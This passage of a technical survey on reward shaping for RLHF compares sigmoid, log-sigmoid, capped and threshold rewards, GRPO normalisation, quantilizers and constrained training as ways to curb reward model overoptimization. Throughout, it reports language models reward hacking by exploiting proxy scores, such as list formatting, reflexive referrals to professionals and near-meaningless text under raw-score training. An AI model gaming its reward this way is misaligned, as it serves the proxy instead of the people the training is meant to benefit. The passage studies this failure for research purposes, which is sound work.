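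As the theory predicts, at roughly equal divergence the model trained on transformed scores gave fewer responses with very low scores and fewer with very high ones. Its high scores were also more trustworthy, in that they agreed better with T5-XXL's scores than equally high scores from the raw-trained model did. Ideal reweighting by score cannot explain this closer agreement, because it leaves the mixture of responses at each score unchanged. The utility seems to have affected which ways of getting a high score the model learned.

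Two habits suggest what the model trained on raw scores had learned. For helpfulness, it often formatted its answers as lists, which earlier work had identified as a way to raise reward model scores. For harmlessness, it often told users to consult a doctor, therapist, lawyer or other professional. Both habits were much less common after training on transformed scores. However, Wang and colleagues found the second habit by analysing the raw-trained model's responses at a divergence of about 14, and then counted words for the relevant professions. This method would miss any shortcut that appeared only in the model trained on transformed scores.

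They also tested the two parts of the transformation separately on the helpfulness task. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, since subtracting a constant for each prompt does not change the optimum. Using the log-sigmoid with a reference of 0 for every prompt gave worse results than training on the raw score. Concavity alone was therefore not enough, because the curve also has to bend at a suitable point for each prompt.

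The experiment did not compare log p with p or with a simple cap at the same reference, so it cannot show that the logarithm matters. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) later proposed using p itself, calculated as the sigmoid of the score difference and averaged over several reference responses.

### Are the probabilities right?

The derivation assumes that the sigmoid of the score difference is the real chance that people prefer the response. Training on raw scores requires less, because if a reward model exaggerates all differences by a factor of 2, a larger β corrects the error. With the log-sigmoid, the same error also moves the point where the utility flattens. A reported lead of 4 would then be a true lead of 2, and the chance of beating the reference would be 88 percent instead of 98. The next reported point would count for 0.018 when it should count for 0.06.

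Small errors in probabilities near 1 do little harm, because log 0.99 and log 0.999 differ by less than 0.01. The serious risk is a response that people would choose 60 percent of the time but that the reward model rates at 99.9 percent. The Bradley-Terry formula can produce this overconfidence by adding up score differences. Suppose annotators accidentally pick the wrong response 5 percent of the time, so even an obvious winner gets only 95 percent of the votes. If A beats B 95 percent of the time and B beats C equally often, the formula predicts that A beats C 99.7 percent of the time, but the same annotators would still choose A only 95 percent of the time.

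*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs et al., 2026) measured how well reward models' probabilities match outcomes on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four responses. Thies and colleagues converted each model's four scores into probabilities with an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula and compared these with how often the predicted choices were right. More accurate models usually had better-calibrated probabilities, but this correlation was weakest for maths and for following precise instructions, where, they suggest, a small mistake can make a whole response wrong. They leave the effect of calibration on language model training to future work. Their measure is an average over all predictions, so a model could do well on it and still be badly overconfident about the few responses with extreme scores, which matter most in training.

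When extreme scores come from errors, taking the logarithm of a probability is still right for the goal of imitating good responses, but the sigmoid may give the wrong probability. In the earlier example with Student-t error, a response scoring 2 was correct 75 percent of the time and one scoring 20 only 55 percent, so the utility should fall from log 0.75 = −0.29 to log 0.55 = −0.60. With a reference of 0, the log-sigmoid instead rises from −0.13 to almost 0.

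### Differences among good responses

Even with perfectly calibrated probabilities, the derivation ignores differences between responses that people would notice, because its goal is only to beat the reference. Wang and colleagues defend the small factor of 1.01 by arguing that if the reference is already good, a person would see little difference between a response that beats it 99 percent of the time and one that beats it 99.9 percent of the time. But the two scores differ by 2.31 points, so under their own model, people comparing the responses directly would prefer the second 91 percent of the time.

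The difference could still be unimportant. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, even though the improvement is tiny. But 91 percent of people might also prefer a complete mathematical proof to a good partial one, and that improvement could be worth more than all the improvements below it. Preference probabilities measure how reliably people choose one response over another, not how much they gain from it. Distinguishing these two cases requires some measure of value other than raw or log-sigmoid scores.

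Wang and colleagues' second defence is that a learned reward model probably cannot reliably tell two such good responses apart. This is plausible and fits the drop in accuracy that Bai and colleagues found among high-scoring pairs. But this defence depends on the reward model's errors, which play no part in the derivation. If the reward model can tell good responses apart and the differences matter, a developer could raise the reference so that those responses fall on the steeper part of the curve.

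## Training with saturating rewards: the Preference as Reward experiments

Wang and colleagues' log-sigmoid utility is the logarithm of the probability that a response beats a reference. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (first published in 2025, revised in 2026), Fu, Zhao and colleagues trained language models on the probability itself, on raw scores and on several other transformed scores. The probability gave the best results, but a linear rescaling of the score did nearly as well, so it is unclear how much the curve itself contributed.

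### The sigmoid reward

Fu and colleagues propose two principles for the reward used in training. It should be bounded, because very high scores can lose their connection to quality and large rewards can make training unstable. It should also rise quickly at first and then level off, because they find that low scores are safer to optimise than high ones. Their method, Preference as Reward, follows both principles:

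reward = sigmoid(r − r_ref).

Here r is the score of the model's response, and r_ref is the score of a response that the starting model wrote to the same prompt. The default reward averages the sigmoid over ten such references, though a single reference worked about as well. Using sigmoid(r), with no reference, gave much worse results.

When training begins, the model's responses are similar to the references, so the score difference is usually near zero. The sigmoid is steepest there, at 0.25 per point. The curve is S-shaped, so it is concave only for responses that score above the reference.

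This reward also flattens earlier than the log-sigmoid, which Wang and colleagues measured from the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores. If those scores have a standard deviation of 1, the log-sigmoid still has a slope of 0.049 at 4 points above the average, compared with 0.018 for a sigmoid centred on the average.

### Results after one epoch

For their main comparison, Fu and colleagues used Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, and about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Their reward model ranked about 70 percent of test pairs correctly. They trained the language model for one epoch (one pass through the data) with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict the reward that a partly written response will earn. Training then favours tokens that led to better results than the critic predicted.

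DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, judged the trained models' answers against the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. The win rates in the table adjust for answer length. MT-Bench is a separate test, scored out of 10.

| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
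| Standardised score | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipped score | 0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Min-max rescaling | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

During training on raw scores, the proxy score kept rising while the win rate fell. When a user asked one model trained this way for slides on chip design in aerospace, it produced a nearly meaningless string of technical and celestial words.

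Clipping limited the reward at any given moment but still failed. It kept scores within one standard deviation of their running mean, so the ceiling could rise as the model's scores rose. Standardising, which subtracts the running mean and divides by the running standard deviation, has the same weakness. The sigmoid instead measures every score against the starting model's responses, which do not change during training.

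The result for raw scores depends heavily on the weak KL penalty. The coefficient β was 0.005, so under ideal training each additional point of raw score would multiply a response's relative probability by e^200. Wang and colleagues had used coefficients of at least 0.09 for raw scores. The win rate of 0.1 percent was therefore measured with almost no penalty, and a developer who tuned β could do better.

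The gap measured after a full epoch is also larger than the gap between the methods' best checkpoints. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid has a limited effect on the best checkpoint's win rate. Its main benefit is that the model stays good for longer during training, so developers don't have to stop at exactly the right time.

### Ceilings, shifted curves and calibration

To test the first principle, Fu and colleagues capped the raw score, for example by replacing every score above 5 with 5. This lowered the final proxy score and raised the win rate. Increasing β from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect without a cap.

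For the second principle, they tried a steeper sigmoid centred 3 points above the reference:

1/(1 + exp(−3(r − r_ref − 3))).

The shifted sigmoid reward also lies between 0 and 1, but about 90 percent of its increase comes between 2 and 4 points above the reference score, and its slope at the reference is only 0.0004. The model learned slowly at first and later began to exploit the reward model. A bounded reward can therefore still fail if most of its increase comes at high scores. But the shifted curve's maximum slope is also three times that of the ordinary sigmoid, so the test does not separate the effect of the shift from the effect of the steeper slope.

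The Preference as Reward experiments also compared the preference probabilities implied by the reward model with the win rates that DeepSeek-V3 measured. The two agreed fairly well up to an implied probability of about 0.8, but above that the implied probabilities predicted win rates poorly. This is direct evidence against trusting high scores, although changes during training in how the models earned their scores may have contributed to the mismatch.

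An implied probability of 0.8 corresponds to a score only 1.4 points above the reference, where the sigmoid's slope is still 0.16, nearly two thirds of its maximum. Raising the implied probability from 0.8 to 1 would add 0.2 to the reward. With β = 0.005, ideal training would multiply a response's relative probability by up to e^40 for that gain. If unreliable scores were the only concern, the reward should flatten sooner or the penalty should be stronger. The sigmoid probably worked as well as it did partly because real training progresses slowly once the slope is small.

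### Four base models and four algorithms

Fu and colleagues then trained four base models on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public dialogue data, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. Besides PPO, they used advantage actor-critic (A2C), a simpler method that also has a critic, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does not. They included direct preference optimisation only as a comparison, because it has no separate reward to transform.

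| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Raw declined; sigmoid kept improving | Raw fell to 40%; sigmoid stayed near 74% | Both mostly stable |
| Gemma2-9B | Raw fell to 0%; sigmoid stable | Raw fell from about 50% to 0%; sigmoid improved slightly | Both declined slightly late in training |
| Llama3.1-8B | Raw collapsed; sigmoid stayed above 60% | Both stable | Raw fell from 68% to 52%; sigmoid ended near 62% |
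| Qwen3-4B-Base | Both improved gradually | Both stable, with little improvement | Raw reached 84%; sigmoid reached 81% |

The sigmoid helped most where training on the raw reward failed badly, and most of those failures involved a critic. On Qwen3 it performed about the same as the raw reward or slightly worse. Direct preference optimisation had a win rate of about 74 percent on Llama, well above either version of GRPO.

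Two of the researchers checked 200 of the comparisons that the judge, GPT-5-nano, had made involving sigmoid-trained versions of Gemma2-2B. They preferred the trained model's response 70 and 71.5 percent of the time, close to the judge's 68.5 percent. This supports the judge's estimates for sigmoid training, but no human directly compared sigmoid-trained responses with raw-trained ones.

### What produced the gain

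The sigmoid gives less weight to high scores, which may be unreliable. It also makes rewards smaller relative to the KL penalty and gives the critic an easier quantity to predict. Only the need to discount high scores is a reason for a concave utility.

Min-max rescaling shows the effect of scale alone. It subtracts the lowest score so far and divides by the range of scores so far. At any moment this is a linear function of the score, so every point counts equally. If scores have ranged over 20 points, each point adds 0.05 to the reward. Dividing by 20 has the same effect on the ideal optimum as raising β from 0.005 to 0.1, the value that improved the win rate with raw scores.

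Scale can also explain why standardising failed, even though it is also linear. The lowest and highest of 33,000 normally distributed scores are typically about 8 standard deviations apart. For such scores, min-max rescaling would make the differences between scores about an eighth as large as standardising does, so the KL penalty would be about eight times as strong relative to them. Fu and colleagues' version of PPO rescales the advantages in each batch, but this does not remove the difference, because the reward already includes the KL penalty by then.

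The sigmoid shrinks the reward for each extra point of score by at least a factor of 4, which also strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward. Without a comparison against raw scores at a well-chosen β, the sigmoid's high win rate after one epoch is weak evidence that its curvature helps. Fu and colleagues got better evidence by training for a second epoch, during which the win rate declined under min-max rescaling but stayed high under the sigmoid. Min-max rescaling gives equal credit for every further point within its current range, whereas the sigmoid gives less and less.

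PPO trains the critic to minimise squared error. Large, variable rewards produce large errors, and *DVPO* (2025) explains that such rewards also make the critic's updates noisy. Fu and colleagues found that critic training was steadier with the sigmoid. They prove that if every reward is between −1 and 1, the variance of the total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount applied to later tokens. With their γ of 0.999, this limit is one million, which is far too loose to explain the improvement. A more useful limit is 0.25, the maximum variance of a single final reward between 0 and 1, leaving aside the KL penalties.

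The collapses during training are stronger evidence that the critic was involved. When Gemma2-2B trained on raw scores with A2C, its proxy score first rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while its win rate fell, as expected if it was exploiting the reward model. Its proxy score then fell to 1.7. A reward model that overrates some responses can explain a high proxy score with low quality, but it can't by itself explain a falling proxy score. The proxy score did not collapse this way under GRPO.

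Developers can stabilise a critic without flattening the reward. *EasyPPO* (Gonzalez, 2026) gives less weight to prompts with highly variable rewards when training the critic, among other changes, and reports stable training on coding, maths and search tasks. But a steadier critic may not be enough. Standardising rewards also keeps them in a moderate range, and it failed completely on UltraFeedback, though its moving baseline may have made the critic harder to train.

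Fu and colleagues take the smaller benefit under GRPO as support for the critic explanation. However, GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses, so shrinking all rewards has almost no effect on training, and the flattening is partly reversed. All three explanations would therefore predict a smaller benefit under GRPO.

The Llama result under GRPO is better evidence for curvature. The sigmoid-trained model finished 10 points ahead, even though GRPO has no critic to stabilise and the change in scale cancelled out. The shape of the curve could still matter because it reduced the differences among the best responses in a group. But on Qwen3, raw scores did better by 3 points.

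In *GEOALIGN*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) also tested the sigmoid under GRPO. On dialogue, the judge's average score rose from 0.835 to 0.849 for one Qwen3 model and from 0.867 to 0.876 for a larger one. On maths, where the reward was 0 or 1, accuracy fell by 0.5 points for the smaller model and rose by 0.2 for the larger. The sigmoid should not affect training on maths, because it only replaces 0 and 1 with two other values, which GRPO's normalisation converts to the same advantages. The maths differences are probably due to chance, and some of the small gains on dialogue may be too.

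The benefit may also depend on the reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used reward shaping as one of several ways to stabilise training. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without these techniques, and results were similar or slightly better. This is consistent with the idea that high scores from a better reward model deserve more trust, but the comparison did not test reward shaping separately.

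### The cost of a flat reward

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when the starting model's responses to a prompt all receive similar rewards. If v is the variance of these rewards, averaged over prompts, the time needed to raise average quality by a given amount grows at least as fast as v^(−1/3) as v shrinks.

One experiment used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true measure of quality, along with a copy that ranked every response in the same order but gave them scores that were closer together. When used to train Pythia-2.8B, the copy improved true quality more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59 to 66 percent of pairs of the model's responses correctly. Across all the rewards tested, the variance of the scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality after one epoch.

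The less accurate reward models did not necessarily keep their advantage. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner with them and sometimes fell. Razin and colleagues also found that policies trained with more accurate reward models usually reached a given quality with less KL divergence. A less flat reward can therefore speed up early training without leading to a better final model.

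The sigmoid avoids slow learning at the start because it is steepest at the reference, but learning can slow later, when scores are well above the reference and the curve is flatter. Suppose a model gives two equally likely responses, scoring 0 and 1 above the reference. Their sigmoid rewards differ by 0.231. If the scores are instead 5 and 6, the rewards differ by only 0.0042, and their variance is about 3,000 times smaller. If every prompt were like this, the minimum training time in Razin and colleagues' theorem would grow by a factor of about 14.

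Slower learning is useful if the extra point is error but harmful if it is real improvement. A hard cap removes any incentive to score above it. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) found that capping reduced reward hacking but treated excellent responses the same as acceptable ones, and sometimes gave worse results than leaving the reward unchanged.

### How GRPO restores small differences

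GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives each one the advantage

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The division can undo much of the sigmoid's flattening. For example, one prompt's responses might score between −1 and 2 relative to the reference, and another's between 5 and 8.

| Prompt | Score minus reference | Sigmoid reward | Reward minus group mean | GRPO advantage |
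|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0.269 | −0.326 | −1.41 |
| A | 0 | 0.500 | −0.095 | −0.41 |
| A | 1 | 0.731 | 0.136 | 0.59 |
| A | 2 | 0.881 | 0.286 | 1.23 |
| B | 5 | 0.9933 | −0.0041 | −1.64 |
| B | 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| B | 7 | 0.9991 | 0.0017 | 0.68 |
| B | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0023 | 0.91 |

Before the division, reward differences on prompt B are about a hundredth as large as those on prompt A, so training would concentrate on prompt A. Afterwards, the advantages on both prompts are about the same size. GRPO therefore pushes the model nearly as hard to improve responses that already score far above the reference as it does to improve mediocre ones.

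Some of the curve's effect remains within each group. With raw scores, the advantages of the responses scoring 7 and 8 would differ by 0.89, but with the sigmoid they differ by only 0.23. Training on prompt B now mostly discourages the response scoring 5, even though that response is already very good by the reward model's standard.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, observed this amplification in image generation, where reward models often give similar images nearly identical scores. They argue that dividing by a small standard deviation turns trivial differences into large advantages, which they blame for models learning to make unnaturally dark or oversaturated images. They instead reward each image by the share of other images in its group that it beats. These win rates stay spread out however good the images become, so this reward doesn't level off as the sigmoid does.

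In another example, a system recommends items and earns a reward based on how many of 40 people named each one. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that dividing by the group's standard deviation can give an item that one person named the same advantage as one that all 40 named. In one run, training broke down and the KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. Training was stable with a length control and a different model, so the paper treats the breakdown as a worst case.

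Developers who want GRPO to give less weight to prompts with high scores can leave out the division by the group's standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that only subtracts the group mean. In the example, this would keep the advantages on prompt B below 0.005 in size. Dividing by a standard deviation calculated over many prompts would also preserve the contrast between A and B, and it kept training stable in the recommendation experiments.

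## Satisficing: stopping at good enough

A sigmoid reward still gives a little more credit for each extra point of proxy score, and GRPO's normalisation can magnify those small differences. A threshold reward gives no extra credit once a response is good enough. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, used the term satisficing for seeking an option that meets a threshold instead of the best one.

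### Two reasons to stop

Simon set out the idea in two papers. "A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice" (1955) replaced the maximising agent of economic theory with one that sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. For example, a person selling a house can set an acceptable price and take an offer that reaches it. "Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment" (1956) described a simple organism searching for food and argued that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not in general optimise.

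Simon argued for stopping at good enough because search and computation are limited. The seller cannot know every future offer, and waiting has a cost. Without these limits, the seller should hold out for the highest price, because a higher price is better. With a reward model, stopping can be right even without these limits, because a higher score may not mean a better response.

### Four rules on one table

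Suppose a starting model gives five kinds of response to a prompt. The overconfident responses sound authoritative but contain mistakes that the reward model misses.

| Kind of response | Share of responses | Proxy score | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Partial | 30% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Sound | 20% | 2 | 1.8 |
| Thorough | 9% | 4 | 2.0 |
| Overconfident | 1% | 9 | 0.5 |

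A random response has an average quality of 0.85. A developer who can draw as many responses as they like might use any of these rules:

| Rule | Responses chosen | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the score | Overconfident | 0.5 |
| Maximise the square root of the score | Overconfident | 0.5 |
| Accept the first response scoring at least 1.5 | 67% sound, 30% thorough, 3% overconfident | 1.82 |
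| Pick at random from the top 10 percent | 90% thorough, 10% overconfident | 1.85 |

Taking the square root doesn't change the ranking, so the first two rules make the same choice. They differ when there is a KL penalty. At β = 1, ideal training on raw scores makes 91 percent of responses overconfident. Training on square roots instead reduces that to 7 percent and raises average quality to 1.28.

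The threshold rule corresponds to a step utility of 1 for scores of at least 1.5 and 0 for lower scores. A steep sigmoid approximates this step. Under sigmoid(k(S − 1.5)) with k = 20, a sound response has a utility of 0.99995 and an overconfident one has a utility of almost exactly 1. Without a penalty, a maximiser would still choose the overconfident response. With a penalty and β = 0.1, the difference in utility changes their relative probability by only 0.05 percent.

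Under an exact step utility, ideal training multiplies the probability of every acceptable response by the same factor, so these responses keep their starting proportions. As β falls towards zero, the probability of an unacceptable response does too. In the limit, training is equivalent to sampling from the starting model until a response passes. Among models whose responses all pass, this one has the lowest KL divergence from the starting model. If 30% of the starting model's responses pass, that divergence is log(1/0.3), or about 1.2.

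### Quantilizers and their bound on cost

Picking at random from the top fraction of options is known as quantilization. Jessica Taylor proposed it in "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization" (2016), which she wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement of her work, describes quantilization as a formal version of satisficing. A quantilizer ranks options by expected utility, and its threshold is a fraction q of the starting distribution. For language model responses ranked by score, and leaving aside ties at the cut-off, its definition is

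Q(y) = π0(y)/q if y is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise.

No response becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. Now let c(y) be any harm that the score leaves out, provided that it is never negative. Multiplying each probability by its harm and adding up gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_π0[c]/q.

A 0.1-quantilizer, which samples from the top 10 percent of the starting model's responses by proxy score, causes at most 10 times the starting model's expected harm. This bound holds even if the developer has not described the harm in advance and does not know which responses cause it.

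MIRI also reports that quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way. For the bound to hold for every possible kind of harm, no response can become more than 1/q times as likely. A quantilizer gets the highest utility possible under that limit because it gives the best responses as much probability as the limit allows, continuing down the ranking until the probabilities add up to one.

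A limit on KL divergence protects much less against rare harms than quantilizing does. A 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3, from the base model. If one in a million of the base model's responses is harmful, at most one in 100,000 of the quantilizer's responses will be. Another model with the same divergence could produce harmful responses about 20 percent of the time if the reward model scored them highly enough.

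Best-of-N also limits harm the way a quantilizer does, because it makes no response more than N times as likely as before. If scores have no ties, the best of 10 responses lies at the 91st percentile on average, compared with the 95th for a 0.1-quantilizer. The quantilizer therefore gets higher scores for the same bound on harm, but its KL divergence is also higher, at 2.3 instead of 1.4.

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. For language models, however, a developer can easily get a close approximation by drawing 32 responses, keeping the four with the highest scores and picking one of them at random. No response becomes more than 8 times as likely as under ordinary sampling. Gui and colleagues' comparison suggests that this would rarely do harm, since the top four were less accurate than all 32 in only six of 65 combinations.

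The protection is of little use if the starting model often causes harm, because it only limits harm to 10 times that level. MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The bound also weakens when a system quantilizes many separate choices. With q = 0.1 at each of five steps, a particular sequence can become up to 100,000 times as likely, so a language model should quantilize whole responses rather than individual tokens.

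### Which acceptable response?

A threshold alone does not determine which acceptable response to give. In the example, a model that always gave overconfident responses and one that always gave thorough responses would both pass every time, but their average quality would be 0.5 and 2.0 respectively. Drawing from the starting model until a response passed gave an average of 1.82 only because that model rarely gave overconfident responses.

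Stuart Armstrong raised a more general form of this objection in a 2011 blog post, "Satisficers want to become maximisers". An agent that only needs to reach a certain level of expected utility has no reason to avoid becoming a maximiser, since maximising is often a reliable way to reach that level. MIRI describes the same problem when an agent builds a maximiser to do its work. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if building a maximiser is a bizarre action under the starting distribution, since quantilizing does little to make such actions common.

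For a language model trained with a step reward, the KL penalty plays a similar role by favouring the starting proportions among acceptable responses. Without the penalty, sound answers and tricks that pass the threshold earn the same reward, so which of them the model learns to produce depends on how training happens to proceed. A developer who wants to satisfice therefore needs to specify both a threshold and a way of choosing among the responses that meet it.

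### How high to set the threshold

Raising the threshold in the example from 1.5 to 9 leaves only overconfident responses and lowers average quality from 1.82 to 0.5. A quantilizer has the same problem if q is 0.01. Its bound on harm still holds but does not ensure that the chosen responses are good.

The earlier example with Student-t error, in which half of all responses are correct, shows the same effect on a continuous scale. If a developer draws responses until one reaches the threshold, the results are as follows:

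| Threshold | Average number of draws | Chance that the accepted response is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 62% |
| 2 | 7.5 | 74% |
| 5 | 92 | 65% |
| 20 | 6,800 | 54% |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 20 requires about 900 times as many draws and makes the accepted response less likely to be correct. Simon's reason for stopping and distrust of the score both favour the lower threshold here. With Gaussian error of variance 1, the two reasons conflict, because raising the threshold from 2 to 5 increases the chance of a correct response from 87 to 99 percent. Kwa and colleagues note that their theorems on selecting scores above a threshold could describe a satisficing agent that chooses at random among acceptable actions. Random choice therefore does not protect such an agent from heavy-tailed error if its threshold is too high.

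A developer could also reject responses with suspiciously high scores. In the table with five kinds of response, accepting only scores between 1.5 and 5 raises average quality from 1.82 to 1.86. The gain is small because the starting model rarely gives overconfident responses. The gain would be much larger for a model that training had already pushed towards overconfidence.

### Capping the average or capping each response

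A developer can apply a limit to each response's score or to the model's average score, and the two can have very different effects. Suppose a model scores 0 on 99.9 percent of its responses and 10,000 on the rest, so its average score is 10. If the reward is the sigmoid of the average, the model receives sigmoid(10), or 0.99995. If the reward is the average of the sigmoids, it receives only 0.5005, because each score of 10,000 counts for at most 1.

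With heavy-tailed scores, reaching that average of 10 may take almost no KL divergence. If the starting model scores 10,000 or more once in a trillion responses, raising that rate to once in a thousand takes a divergence of about 0.02. This is why Kwa and colleagues warn against applying a sigmoid to the average. Once that sigmoid is close to its maximum, reducing the divergence can improve the objective more than raising the average further, and they conclude that every near-optimal model then has nearly the same true quality as the starting model.

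A limit on the average causes problems even without heavy tails. Suppose that a developer wants the average score to reach θ with as little KL divergence as possible. The solution is

π(y) ∝ π0(y) exp(λS(y)),

where λ is whatever number produces the right average. This is the same model that ordinary training on raw scores gives with β = 1/λ. A target for the average is therefore a way of choosing the KL penalty, and within the trained model every point of score still has the same value.

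The accept-first rule with a threshold of 1.5 gives an average score of 2.83. Training on raw scores to reach the same average makes 15 percent of responses overconfident, compared with 3 percent under the rule, and gives an average quality of 1.10 instead of 1.82. Raw-score training needs less KL divergence, 0.39 instead of 1.20, but allowing more would not help, because no value of β in this example raises its average quality above about 1.1.

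### Constrained training

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested thresholds on average scores. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the model's wording matched the line in the dataset. The other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. They averaged several other automatic measures of the text's quality and diversity as a stand-in for true quality.

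They use "proxy point" to mean the score at which true quality starts to fall. To find it, they trained models on each of the two rewards alone, without a KL penalty, and measured true quality as training went on. It rose and then fell for both rewards. They then fitted a surface to quality as a function of both scores and took its highest point as a pair of thresholds. These differed from the proxy points found separately, because the two rewards were correlated and raising one also changed the other.

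Finding a proxy point requires measuring true quality, because the proxy score can keep rising past that point. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that all their methods need at least some access to the true measure, and they suggest occasionally pausing training to ask human evaluators.

Their most successful method keeps the model as close as possible to the starting model while requiring each average score to equal its threshold. During training, it raises the weight on a reward when its score is too low and lowers the weight when the score is too high. The weight can become negative, so that training pushes the score back down. A variant only requires scores to be at least as high as their thresholds, and its weights cannot become negative.

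Both methods reached higher true quality than ordinary PPO with fixed weights. The method with exact targets finished slightly ahead, possibly because the variant let the intent score drift past its threshold. PPO was tuned too, using the best weights from ten initial runs, the same number as in the search for the thresholds. Exact targets also gave more stable results than PPO when training lasted three times as long. A third method maximised the rewards while keeping each average below its threshold. It did less well, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

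The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. Setting them 10 percent lower made quality rise faster at first but level off sooner, and setting them 10 percent higher pushed the scores past their useful range. Thresholds from the joint surface also worked better than the separate proxy points.

To avoid many preliminary runs, Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for thresholds during a single run. An algorithm proposed a pair of thresholds, training moved the scores to them, and a measurement of true quality guided the next proposal. This gave strong results with much less computation. They caution that the range of achievable thresholds was small, so the search had a moderate chance of starting near a good pair.

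These results support stopping at a measured point, but are weak evidence for a concave utility over individual responses. The thresholds apply to averages, so the ideal solution still adds up raw scores with constant weights. Much of the benefit may come from finding good weights and a good stopping point. The experiment also used one small model, one dataset and automatic measures instead of human evaluation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single learned reward model, using a gold model to find the proxy point. With only one reward, the ideal solution is the same as that of ordinary training with a well-chosen β.

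### Early stopping

A simpler method is to measure quality during training and stop when it declines. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that measuring quality with human raters is expensive, and that stopping this way works poorly with several rewards because each stops being useful at a different score.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proposes a stopping rule based on geometry. The researchers first optimised proxies in small simulated environments, such as grids, trees and random networks of states. Each proxy was a mixture of the true reward and another random reward. Optimising the proxy eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3 percent of experiments.

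A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state. Total reward is a linear function of these frequencies, so for each reward function there is a direction in which total reward increases fastest. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face and has to turn. After the turn, true reward can keep rising or start to fall.

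Suppose a developer knows that the directions of the true and proxy rewards differ by at most 30 degrees. As long as training moves within 60 degrees of the proxy's direction, it stays within 90 degrees of the true reward's direction, so true reward cannot fall. Beyond 60 degrees, it could fall. Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to derive an early stopping method that provably avoids a decline in true reward. With this method, the developer needs a limit on how wrong the proxy can be instead of repeated measurements of quality. For a learned reward model, setting that limit would itself require evidence about true quality.

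### Satisficing when the model answers

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea while a model is writing, without further training. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one reward, such as helpfulness, while requiring others, such as harmlessness, to reach a threshold. At each step it samples completions for ten candidate next tokens to estimate the rewards each token would lead to. It then weights the tokens to favour the main reward, counting the other rewards more when they would otherwise miss their thresholds. The thresholds apply to the expected reward over possible next tokens, so an individual response can still fall short.

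The researchers first checked whether a threshold made sense for harmlessness. They drew 20 responses to each prompt from Zephyr-7B, an open language model, and divided the range of scores, from −36 to 0, into six equal bins. GPT-4 judged how many responses in each bin were harmless. Above a score of −12, it judged more than 90 percent harmless. This directly measures how expected quality changes with score, using GPT-4 in place of people, and the curve flattens at the top. Part of the flattening occurs because the share judged harmless cannot exceed 100 percent. Samples of 20 also rarely include the extreme scores that stronger optimisation would reach.

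On a safety dataset, SITAlign's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3 percent better than that of a method maximising a weighted sum of the rewards. The weighted-sum method did better on harmlessness, so the two made different trade-offs, and other weights might have narrowed the helpfulness gap. As SITAlign's threshold was raised, harmlessness increased only slightly and then levelled off, while helpfulness fell. This supports using a threshold for a secondary reward, rather than maximising it, when increasing that reward further would reduce helpfulness. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether satisficing also reduces overoptimization. SITAlign still maximises its main reward, so errors in that reward can still lead to worse outputs.

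## Rubric-based rewards: repairing the high end instead of flattening it

Thresholds and concave utilities leave the reward model's errors in place but limit how much training can exploit them. Developers can instead try to make high scores more accurate. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors among the best responses cause most of the harm in training. It tries to correct these errors with rubrics, lists of criteria for judging the responses to a particular prompt.

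### Why errors at the top matter most

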